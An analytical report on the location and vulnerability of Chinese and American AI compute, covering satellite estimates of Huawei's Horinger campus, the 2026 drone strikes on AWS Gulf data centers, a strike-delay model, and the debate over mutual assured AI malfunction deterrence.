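Chinese companies rarely publish how many AI chips a site contains. In a November 2026 study, Cottier and Bye estimated the number at Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot, mostly from photographs. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat that the building has to remove, so a building's cooling capacity gives a rough upper limit on how much computing equipment it can run.

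Cottier and Bye identified the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat they could remove. They left out one zone of the campus because it had so few cooling units that it probably had no powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of computing equipment. Moving fans and water vapor showed that some of the buildings were running.

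Epoch AI then estimated which chips were inside. It reduced the capacity from 286 MW to about 216 MW because about 76% of the area's racks were reportedly occupied. It assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after they are sold, and matched each building's opening date to the Ascends available at the time. One building had not yet opened. The other three had an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, for a total of 81,000 H100e.

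That was about 7% of Colossus 2's compute in early November. By the end of the month, Colossus 2 had grown and the share had fallen to 5.5%. Epoch AI expects Horinger's fourth building to open in late December. The share should then return to about 7%, unless Colossus 2 grows again first.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that its figures for computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The range for Horinger's compute is wider because photographs don't show which chips are in the racks, but even the top of that range is only 13% of Colossus 2's compute in early November.

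### Planned and installed capacity in Inner Mongolia

Announcements from the region often give a campus's planned size as if it were already built. When the energy company Envision opened its Ulanqab campus in August, Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) called it the world's largest single AI computing facility, with room for a million chips and a planned capacity of 2 GW. The first phase is 120 MW, according to Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists the campus as operational only from November 1, with 118 MW of power, about 6% of the planned capacity, and computing power equivalent to 48,000 H100 chips.

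DeepSeek's project is at an earlier stage. The company plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). A month earlier, China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and the city had not committed to a data center, and that DeepSeek was renting a limited amount of equipment from local providers.

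| Campus | Installed (H100e) | Planned or projected |
|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | 123,000 | 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 81,000 | 141,000 H100e in early 2028 |
| Envision, Ulanqab | 48,000 | Up to 1 million chips, no date |
| DeepSeek, Inner Mongolia | None known | At least 160,000 chips, partly running by early 2028 |

*DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (Oladimeji, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report for the opening date of DeepSeek's site. The site's 160,000 chips would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has today. They would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI's model projects Huawei will make in 2026, and that model probably overstates the supply of Chinese memory. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference (running finished models for users) and has no current plans to train on them. Even if the cluster opens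 on schedule, it will do little to spread China's training capacity over more sites.

### Distance, cities and borders

The United States has military bases in South Korea and Japan, roughly 1,000 to 2,000 km from Beijing. China has no bases near the American mainland, which is about 7,000 km from Chinese soil at the closest point. American conventional forces could therefore threaten data centers in eastern China much more easily than Chinese forces could threaten those in Texas or Ohio. Inner Mongolia is somewhat safer than the coast, but it is still far closer to American forces than any American campus is to Chinese forces. Distance offers much less protection against sabotage, cyberattacks or intercontinental missiles.

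Both countries also have a lot of computing near their capitals. Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing together have 17% of the world's capacity in large data centers run by cloud companies, according to TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World's Top 20 Datacenter Markets*. That figure includes ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. The newest American AI campuses are spread more widely across the South and Midwest. China can move training inland, but some other work must stay near users in the east, who need quick answers. Parts of Inner Mongolia are close enough. More than 60% of the region's computing capacity serves Beijing, according to *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026), and the network delay from the city of Ulanqab is about 4 milliseconds.

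Compute abroad is the most exposed, because its users depend on another country's defenses. China's main exposure is the roughly 1 million H100e that its companies rent abroad, which is over a fifth of the compute they can use. American companies also have foreign sites and are planning larger ones. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates could have 2 million H100e, owned by the Emirati company G42, at the start of 2028. That would be only about 2% of American compute then, but nearly a fifth of OpenAI's if the company's compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

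### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iran attacked data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in retaliation for an American and Israeli military campaign. Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported that drones hit two facilities in the UAE and that another drone damaged a facility in Bahrain by landing nearby. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power to the buildings, and water used to suppress fires caused further damage.

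AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers meant to back each other up. Customers who keep copies in two zones can normally survive the loss of one. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at the same time, so this protection failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Bahrain lost one zone in March and another in April, which took the whole region offline.

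Recovery went worse than AWS had expected. At the end of April, it said restoring operations would take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). On September 15, it said it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). AWS is replacing equipment in the UAE and still working on the other two zones there. It plans to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

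Most customers had already moved by restoring backups in other AWS regions or copying whatever data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). This worked because AWS is large enough for its other regions to take on the ordinary cloud work of two small ones. An AI lab that lost a quarter of its chips would have a harder time, since nobody keeps that many spare.

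The strikes did little harm to American AI as a whole. Neither region is among the large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks. In April, Epoch AI judged that even a long crisis in the Gulf probably wouldn't derail the construction of AI data centers, though it could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment. The strikes matter more because they show that building abroad can put American-owned data centers within an enemy's reach. These were a few hundred kilometers from Iran, whose drones could not have reached Ohio. A company that builds abroad is exposed to its host country's enemies, and its own government's presence there may also attract attacks. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence work.

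Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a site's physical safety. Stronger buildings and air defenses cost a lot and may not stop repeated cheap drone attacks. Brookings recommends that the government decide which work can safely go to which countries, not that American companies stay at home. Training has the weakest case for going abroad because it doesn't need to be near users. The main argument for sending it to the Gulf is that power, land and money are easier to get there.

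### Which country can spare less?

The United States is slightly more exposed to the loss of its largest campus, which has 4% of its compute, compared with 3% for China's largest. But China is about ten times as exposed to the loss of a given amount of compute. Losing 100,000 H100e would remove 2.7% of China's compute at home and 0.3% of the United States'.

Physical damage usually affects a whole site, so the count by campus is the better guide to it. By that count, the two countries differ little in exposure. If both lost their five largest campuses, the American lead in domestic compute would fall from about 10.1 to 1 to about 9.7 to 1. That change is much smaller than the error in the estimates for China.

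How soon each side could replace lost chips depends on how fast it normally adds new ones. At its present growth rate, the United States adds about 94,000 H100e a day, so its largest campus holds 16 days' worth of new chips and its five largest together hold about seven weeks' worth. China adds roughly 4,600 H100e a day, counting smuggled and imported chips. Its largest campus holds about four weeks' worth, and its five largest together hold over ten weeks' worth.

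The United States would find it harder than China to house the replacements. It is short of powered sites, and losing five campuses would remove sites with 4.4 GW of power. China has spare halls and builds quickly. Caixin Global reports that a modular data center in Ulanqab can be ready in 100 days, but satellite images suggest that construction usually takes much longer. Horinger's buildings took about two years on average from the first structure to full operation, and VNET's first buildings in Ulanqab took about a year from land clearing.

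For frontier AI, China's small total number of chips is probably the greater weakness. If a leading lab lost its main campus, China would have fewer chips to reassign from other work than the United States would, and many of China's are the wrong kind or in the wrong place.

### Can training move to surviving sites?

A training run can move if a recent copy of the model survives somewhere else. The copy has to include the model's parameters and the optimizer's records of how each one has been changing. A common setup uses about 14 bytes per parameter, so a model with 2 trillion parameters would need about 28 terabytes. A link of 100 gigabits per second could send this to another campus in about 40 minutes. A developer that stores its only copy beside the chips could lose both in an attack like the Gulf strikes.

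Finding enough chips is harder. If Colossus 2 went down halfway through a 90-day run that used the whole site, the next-largest American campus could finish the remaining 45 days of work in about 65, assuming that its chips performed equally well and its owner stopped all other work on them. In China, a similar move from VNET's Ulanqab campus to Horinger would stretch 45 days of work to 68. Losing one campus would therefore delay the run by about three weeks in either country.

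Further losses would hurt China more. The next-largest known Chinese campus after Horinger has 53,000 H100e, less than half as many as Ulanqab. The United States could lose its five largest campuses and still have one with at least 450,000 H100e, more than three times as many as China's largest has today.

The replacement chips also have to be compatible. Software tuned for Nvidia's chips will not run unchanged on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascends, and engineers may need weeks or months to adapt a large run. Anthropic is better placed than most because it already uses campuses with Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips. In China, a single site can have several kinds of chip. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's campus at Wuhu, in the east, has three kinds of Ascend and more than 80,000 Nvidia H20s, which would be awkward to combine for a single run.

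If no surviving campus is large enough for a training run, a developer can split the run among several. Each site trains on different data and regularly exchanges updates with the others so that they all work on the same model. For a model with 2 trillion parameters at two bytes each, an update is 4 terabytes. Sending it would take more than five minutes at 100 gigabits per second, so if the sites exchanged updates after every minute of training, their chips would be idle most of the time. At 10 terabits per second, it would take about three seconds. Developers can also exchange updates less often or compress them, though this may make training less effective.

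Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, so the method works for serious models when one company controls the sites and the links. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by a data center services company, describes a more ambitious Chinese project, a test network that opened in December 2025, connects 40 cities and can supposedly reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. That figure probably comes from favorable tests with matching equipment, which few of those cities would have. If it did hold for frontier training, China could use its scattered sites as a reserve.

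Serving users is easier to move to another site than training is, because each request needs only a small group of chips and can go to any site that has a copy of the model. The surviving sites would handle more requests, so users would get slower answers or lower usage limits. A government that cared mainly about the AI race could accept that and keep the best remaining campuses for training.

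## Do models of strikes favor one side, and does that make strikes more likely?

A public model of strikes on AI compute, released in 2026, favors the United States. In it, neither country can stop the other for good, and a Chinese first strike is almost infeasible. The case against a Chinese strike is strong for data centers in the United States but much weaker for chip plants in Taiwan, where China could do the most damage with the least harm to its own AI program.

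### How the model turns lost chips into lost time

The model measures an attack by how long it delays the target country in reaching a chosen level of AI. One such level is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The calculation has four steps.

- Express the chosen level as an amount of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm needs half as much computing for the same result, effective compute doubles without any new chips.
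- Forecast the world's physical compute, and divide it between countries and sites using Epoch AI's data.
- Estimate how fast algorithms will improve, using a model from the AI Futures Project. More compute speeds this up, because researchers need chips to test ideas and AI systems do a growing share of the research.
- Remove the compute that an attack would destroy, run the forecast again and compare the dates.

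Losing chips therefore slows research as well as training. But once AI does most of the research, algorithms improve so fast that a country can reach the chosen level with far fewer chips than it planned.

In the model, China starts with about 14% of the world's compute, which matches ChinaTalk's count of 2.8 million H100e out of 20 million worldwide. That share falls to 9% by the date of the strike, on the assumption that China will have lost some of its imported, smuggled and rented chips. China's actual share has already fallen about that far, mainly because the rest of the world has added compute faster. At the end of 2026, Chinese companies will have about 4.7 million H100e, including rented chips, out of roughly 50 million worldwide.

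### Which attacks cause the longest delays?

In the model, destroying 50% to 90% of a country's installed compute in a single attack has little effect on the date, because the country adds more new compute each year than it did the year before. In the stock-and-flow calculation, too, a program that grows 2.5-fold a year and loses 90% of its chips would be only about two months behind its old path two years later.

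Attacks on chip plants cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but the benefit shrinks as the defender installs more of the chips it needs.

| Attack | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Installed compute only | Short delay, which new chips soon make up |
| Chip plants only | Much longer peak delay, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both at once | Similar peak delay, which stays long for attacks that come later |
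| Both at once, then 90% of new compute as it comes online | Longest delay, but requires attacks to continue indefinitely |

Combining the first two attacks works better late in development because a country that has lost its installed chips needs new ones more. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. The delays across all the scenarios range from roughly one to five years.

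An attack on chip plants would delay the defender most if it came years before superintelligence, when governments have the least evidence that superintelligence is coming. By the time the evidence is convincing, the defender may already have enough chips to build it. A government that believes in superintelligence early therefore has a reason to attack before others are persuaded, which makes the early years more dangerous.

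The model assumes the defender keeps building on its original schedule. Private investors might not want to pay for more data centers after an enemy destroyed several, and the delay would be longer if the government didn't pay instead.

The model probably also overstates how much an attacker could destroy. It assumes that a few dozen sites hold most of each country's compute, but the large sites that Epoch AI tracks held only 26% of the world's compute in March 2026. Destroying half of American compute would mean attacking many smaller sites too.

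### Putting the surviving chips in one lab

After an attack, a government could protect its leading lab by taking chips from everyone else. In the model, the government gives one company 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of all later additions, and the company uses all of it for research instead of serving customers. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centers and chip plants.

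The effect is so large because OpenAI uses only about 12% of American compute, or 4.4 million of the 37.5 million H100e in the United States at the end of 2026. Giving it 90% would raise its total to almost 34 million, which it would need more than two years to reach at its present rate of growth. If China stopped chip production in Taiwan and Washington responded this way, the leading American lab could have more compute for the next two years than if China had done nothing. Even after a strike that destroyed 87% of American compute, 90% of the remainder would match what OpenAI has now.

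The real gain would be smaller, because OpenAI would have to adapt its software to chips designed by Google and Amazon, and Washington would have to take computing away from the rest of the economy. A government could also concentrate its compute without waiting for an attack, so counting the whole gain as a result of the attack is a little misleading.

Concentration helps more if the leading lab starts with a small share. Going from 12% to 90% of a country's chips multiplies a lab's compute by nearly eight. If China's largest user already had 20% of the country's chips, a guess based on ByteDance's share of data center capacity, the gain would be 4.5-fold. The larger gain probably gives the United States another advantage, although China's government could take control of private chips more easily.

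### Is a Chinese first strike nearly infeasible?

In the model, China would struggle to strike first for four reasons. It would have to destroy more sites than the United States would, its military has much less reach overseas, it would lose its own supply of Nvidia chips, and the United States would retaliate.

The first two reasons are strong for data centers. The United States has more than 20 known campuses above 100,000 H100e, and China has one. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* argues that keeping most data centers at home protects both countries from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. China, however, would have to cross an ocean to carry out such an attack. Neither reason applies to Taiwan, which is next to China and has only a few important plants.

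The third reason is hard to reconcile with the model's inputs. Chinese-designed chips make up 32% of ChinaTalk's total, or about 4.5 percentage points of China's 14% share. If the fall to 9% comes entirely from foreign chips, about half of what remains is Chinese-designed. The model therefore assumes that China will lose much of its foreign supply, but the third reason depends on that supply discouraging an attack. In 2026, when China imported little, it would have lost 12% of its compute in a year without Taiwan's chips, while the United States would have lost nearly 60%.

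Retaliation is a better reason. The table extends the example in which Taiwan made no chips in 2026 by adding possible American responses. All figures are for the end of the year.

| Event | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal production | 37.5 million H100e | 4.7 million | 8 to 1 |
| No chips from Taiwan | 15 million | 4.1 million | 3.6 to 1 |
| The same, and China loses all rented compute | 15 million | 3.1 million | 4.8 to 1 |
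| The same, and China's own chip production stops | 15 million | 2 million | 7.5 to 1 |

If China attacked and the United States did nothing in response, China would more than halve the American lead. If the United States cut off China's rented compute and stopped its chip production, the lead would be almost the same as in peacetime, so China would gain very little from the war. If China also lost a fifth of its remaining chips, the American lead would be about 9 to 1, larger than if China had never attacked.

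So a Chinese attack on Taiwan's chip industry is feasible, but its value to China's AI program depends on American restraint. An attack on data centers in the United States would probably fail, or do too little damage to matter.

Power supply could change the model's results for installed compute, because the model counts chips and assumes that new ones will have somewhere to run. Suppose each country loses half its installed chips and its planned deliveries continue. After a year, the United States has 20% less compute than expected and China has 27% less. But damage to American campuses that are still expanding could leave new chips without power. If half the year's new American chips had to wait in storage, the American shortfall would rise to 50%. China could put its new chips in data centers that are now idle.

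The two countries' losses would be equal if only about 12% of new American chips lacked power. A model that leaves out power therefore favors the United States in any scenario that damages whole campuses. But whether a model counts power has little effect on how practical a Chinese strike on the American mainland would be, because China would still have to reach the sites.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

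The strike model tests an idea that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang published in 2025. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of nuclear strategy. Under MAIM, a state that aggressively tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it has a reason not to try.

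*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument. A country with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would act before it succeeded. The most likely route to such a lead is what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. This could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one, or leave nobody in control of the result.

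MAIM is partly a prediction that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone approves. It is also a recommendation to make those threats less dangerous by agreeing on warning steps, discussing which projects would provoke a response and developing ways to check what each side is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence could keep the peace for some years and then develop into an agreement that both sides can verify.

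### Does it need equal vulnerability?

MAIM requires the country most likely to reach superintelligence first to believe that its rival can stop it or slow it enough to spoil the attempt. The two countries don't have to lose the same share of their compute. The United States is currently the more likely to get there first, so China's ability to delay American AI matters more than the reverse.

China may need to delay the United States only briefly to catch up. American labs were about six months ahead of Chinese ones when Wildeford and Delaney analyzed the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. If China could delay the United States by a year and keep up its own pace, it could catch up. It could not keep up that pace if American retaliation stopped its chip production, or if it needed far more compute to match the American labs' next models.

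Very unequal vulnerability is a serious problem. If the United States could halt Chinese AI but China could do nothing in return, MAIM would restrain only China, the country that is behind. Leaving Taiwan aside, that is close to the position today, so Taiwan is probably China's best means of deterring an American bid for dominance.

Moving chip production and packaging to Arizona makes the United States less vulnerable to a blockade, and so harder for China to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They are mainly concerned with AI development itself, but Chinese leaders might see a self-sufficient American chip industry the same way. That industry would still take years to build, and few American officials would want to remain dependent on Taiwan to reassure Beijing.

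### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD and find that most of what makes nuclear deterrence work is missing or uncertain under MAIM. A government can see a nuclear attack coming, knows who launched it and can be confident of hitting back. AI progress is gradual, partly hidden and hard to interpret, so it is unclear when a government should act. Sabotage might fail, or a government might not attempt it for fear of retaliation. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

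Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by preventing a rival from succeeding, so it needs neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. This answers part of the comparison with MAD, but not the objection that a government may be too afraid of retaliation to carry out the sabotage. That fear looks well founded in the American case.

They also defend vague limits. American officials have never said exactly how large a cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet no country has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. A fully automated research program could serve as a clearer limit. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that such a program could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months to years by most projections.

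The argument depends heavily on this speed. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the argument assumes a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time to prevent superintelligence. That assumption is harder to satisfy in the strike model, because an attack that waits for clear evidence gains three years at most.

In Delaney, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the argument becomes three claims, each with a rough probability that assumes the earlier claims are true.

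| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects superintelligence in American hands alone to strip it of nearly all its power | 70% |
| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying them gives about 25%, but the result is sensitive to small changes. It would be 51% if each claim had an 80% probability, and 13% if each had a 50% probability. The second claim looks too optimistic if it means attacks on the American mainland, though a Taiwan blockade would easily delay installed compute by six months. The blockade might not delay the leading lab at all if the government concentrated the remaining chips.

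Delaney lists several reasons for China to hold back. Its leaders may expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models, and an attack on American soil could lead to nuclear war. The United States also might not be able to tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a nuclear warhead. But if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, an attack on data centers would seem much less extreme.

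Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that if a country must give up its AI project to avoid sabotage, it loses as much by giving in as it would from the attack. A country that expects sabotage to delay it by at most three years may therefore prefer to continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still push a country toward safer methods and force it to spend money on protection. That is plausible, but weaker than the claim that MAIM would prevent a race.

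A comment on the forum post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that cyberattacks, a less violent form of sabotage, would disable AI projects for only days or weeks, and that dozens of campuses belonging to different companies would be hard to stop at the same time. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) gives, as an example of the hype around military AI, the idea that superintelligence creates an opening for a disarming strike.

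### Can either country see what the other is doing?

A government's threat to stop a dangerous project is useful only if that government can recognize such a project. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons why recognizing one may be difficult.

- Chips and data centers are easy to count, but better algorithms can produce a large advance with little new hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025.
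- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can detect and interpret it.
- Many labs and sites are working at once, so agencies have too much to watch.
- Spying can provoke the rival, especially if the same operation that monitors a project also steals its technology.

Because of these problems, a government might attack a harmless project, such as a large data center for ordinary cloud services, or miss one that was about to succeed. If each side fears that the other will strike first, both have a reason to act on weak evidence.

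Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information is dangerous but argue that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. Talks and inspections would reduce it. They are right that governments would spy on each other and plan sabotage even without MAIM. But under MAIM, governments would also try to make the threat of sabotage more credible, and a government that is more ready to attack will do more damage when it misreads the evidence.

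The two sides also have unequal information. Arnold thinks China can currently learn about its rival more easily because American labs have poor security and China's system makes foreign spying harder. Public estimates show a similar difference. Epoch AI's high estimate of the compute at Huawei's Horinger campus is nearly four times its low one. American intelligence agencies presumably know more, but if they face anything like this uncertainty, Washington is more likely than Beijing to mistake an ordinary site for a dangerous one. China's larger problem may be interpreting American progress.

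### Who has more reason to strike?

One argument is that the country that is behind has more reason to strike, because it will lose the race if nothing changes. Another is that the country that would lose less has less to deter it from striking. A simple calculation shows how the two arguments combine.

Let q be the chance that a rival comes to dominate a country that does nothing, and r the chance if the country strikes first. D is the harm of being dominated. C is the expected cost of the strike, including retaliation, economic damage and own-side loss. A strike is worthwhile if

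(q − r) × D > C

Suppose D is 100 and C is 15. If a strike lowers the chance of domination from 50% to 30%, it is worth 20, which is more than C, so a government might attack. If it lowers the chance from 20% to 12%, it is worth only 8, which is less than C. Being behind raises q, and depending less on Taiwan lowers C.

Both arguments apply to China in a Taiwan crisis, because it has less compute than the United States and would lose a much smaller share of it. Lawfare says it is unclear whether Xi Jinping and other leaders believe that AI with broadly human-level abilities is close, but faster American progress and continued chip controls could convince them. Beijing might then look for ways to slow American AI. It already responds to American technology restrictions by targeting sensitive supply chains, which is much less dangerous than war.

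The second argument is weaker than it looks, because AI is only a small part of C. Nuclear escalation and a deep recession would matter far more to Beijing than the lost compute. This also limits the effect of Taiwan's "silicon shield."

Delaying the United States helps China only if China can use the extra time. At the output Huawei might reach by 2028 using Chinese memory, China could not close the hardware gap during a delay of one to three years. It would instead have to use the delay to improve its algorithms, steal models or negotiate a slowdown. China would be more tempted to strike if its memory production rose quickly, because each year of delay would then help it more.

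The United States can reach Chinese data centers more easily than China can reach American ones, and it could attack without losing its own chip supply, at least at first. But it has little reason to attack while it is ahead. That would change if China seemed likely to reach a decisive breakthrough first.

Russia has even less to lose in AI than China. Delaney thinks this could give Russia more reason for sabotage, because it cannot compete in any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI program might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. So even if the United States and China became equally vulnerable to each other, a third nuclear power could still upset the balance.

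### Rehearsing an intervention

In August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* recommended that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration.

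The options for the exercise would include diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and military force. The press mostly covered military force. Wilkins (2026) put it in the headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, and the Chinese news portal China.com called the idea extremely reckless in a headline of its own. Stokes was more cautious, and the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes the report as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

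CNAS gives several reasons not to assume a strike would be necessary. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the central goal of China's AI industry. A country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military power, and that could be slow or fail. CNAS also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. If the copying or theft worked, q would be lower and a strike would be less valuable.

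An exercise could make intervention less likely by showing officials how little they know about Chinese projects, how briefly intervention might delay them and how China might respond. It could also make military action seem more practical, and lead Beijing to hide its projects or prepare its own attacks. CNAS proposes the exercise alongside diplomatic channels to China that would put AGI on the agenda. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.
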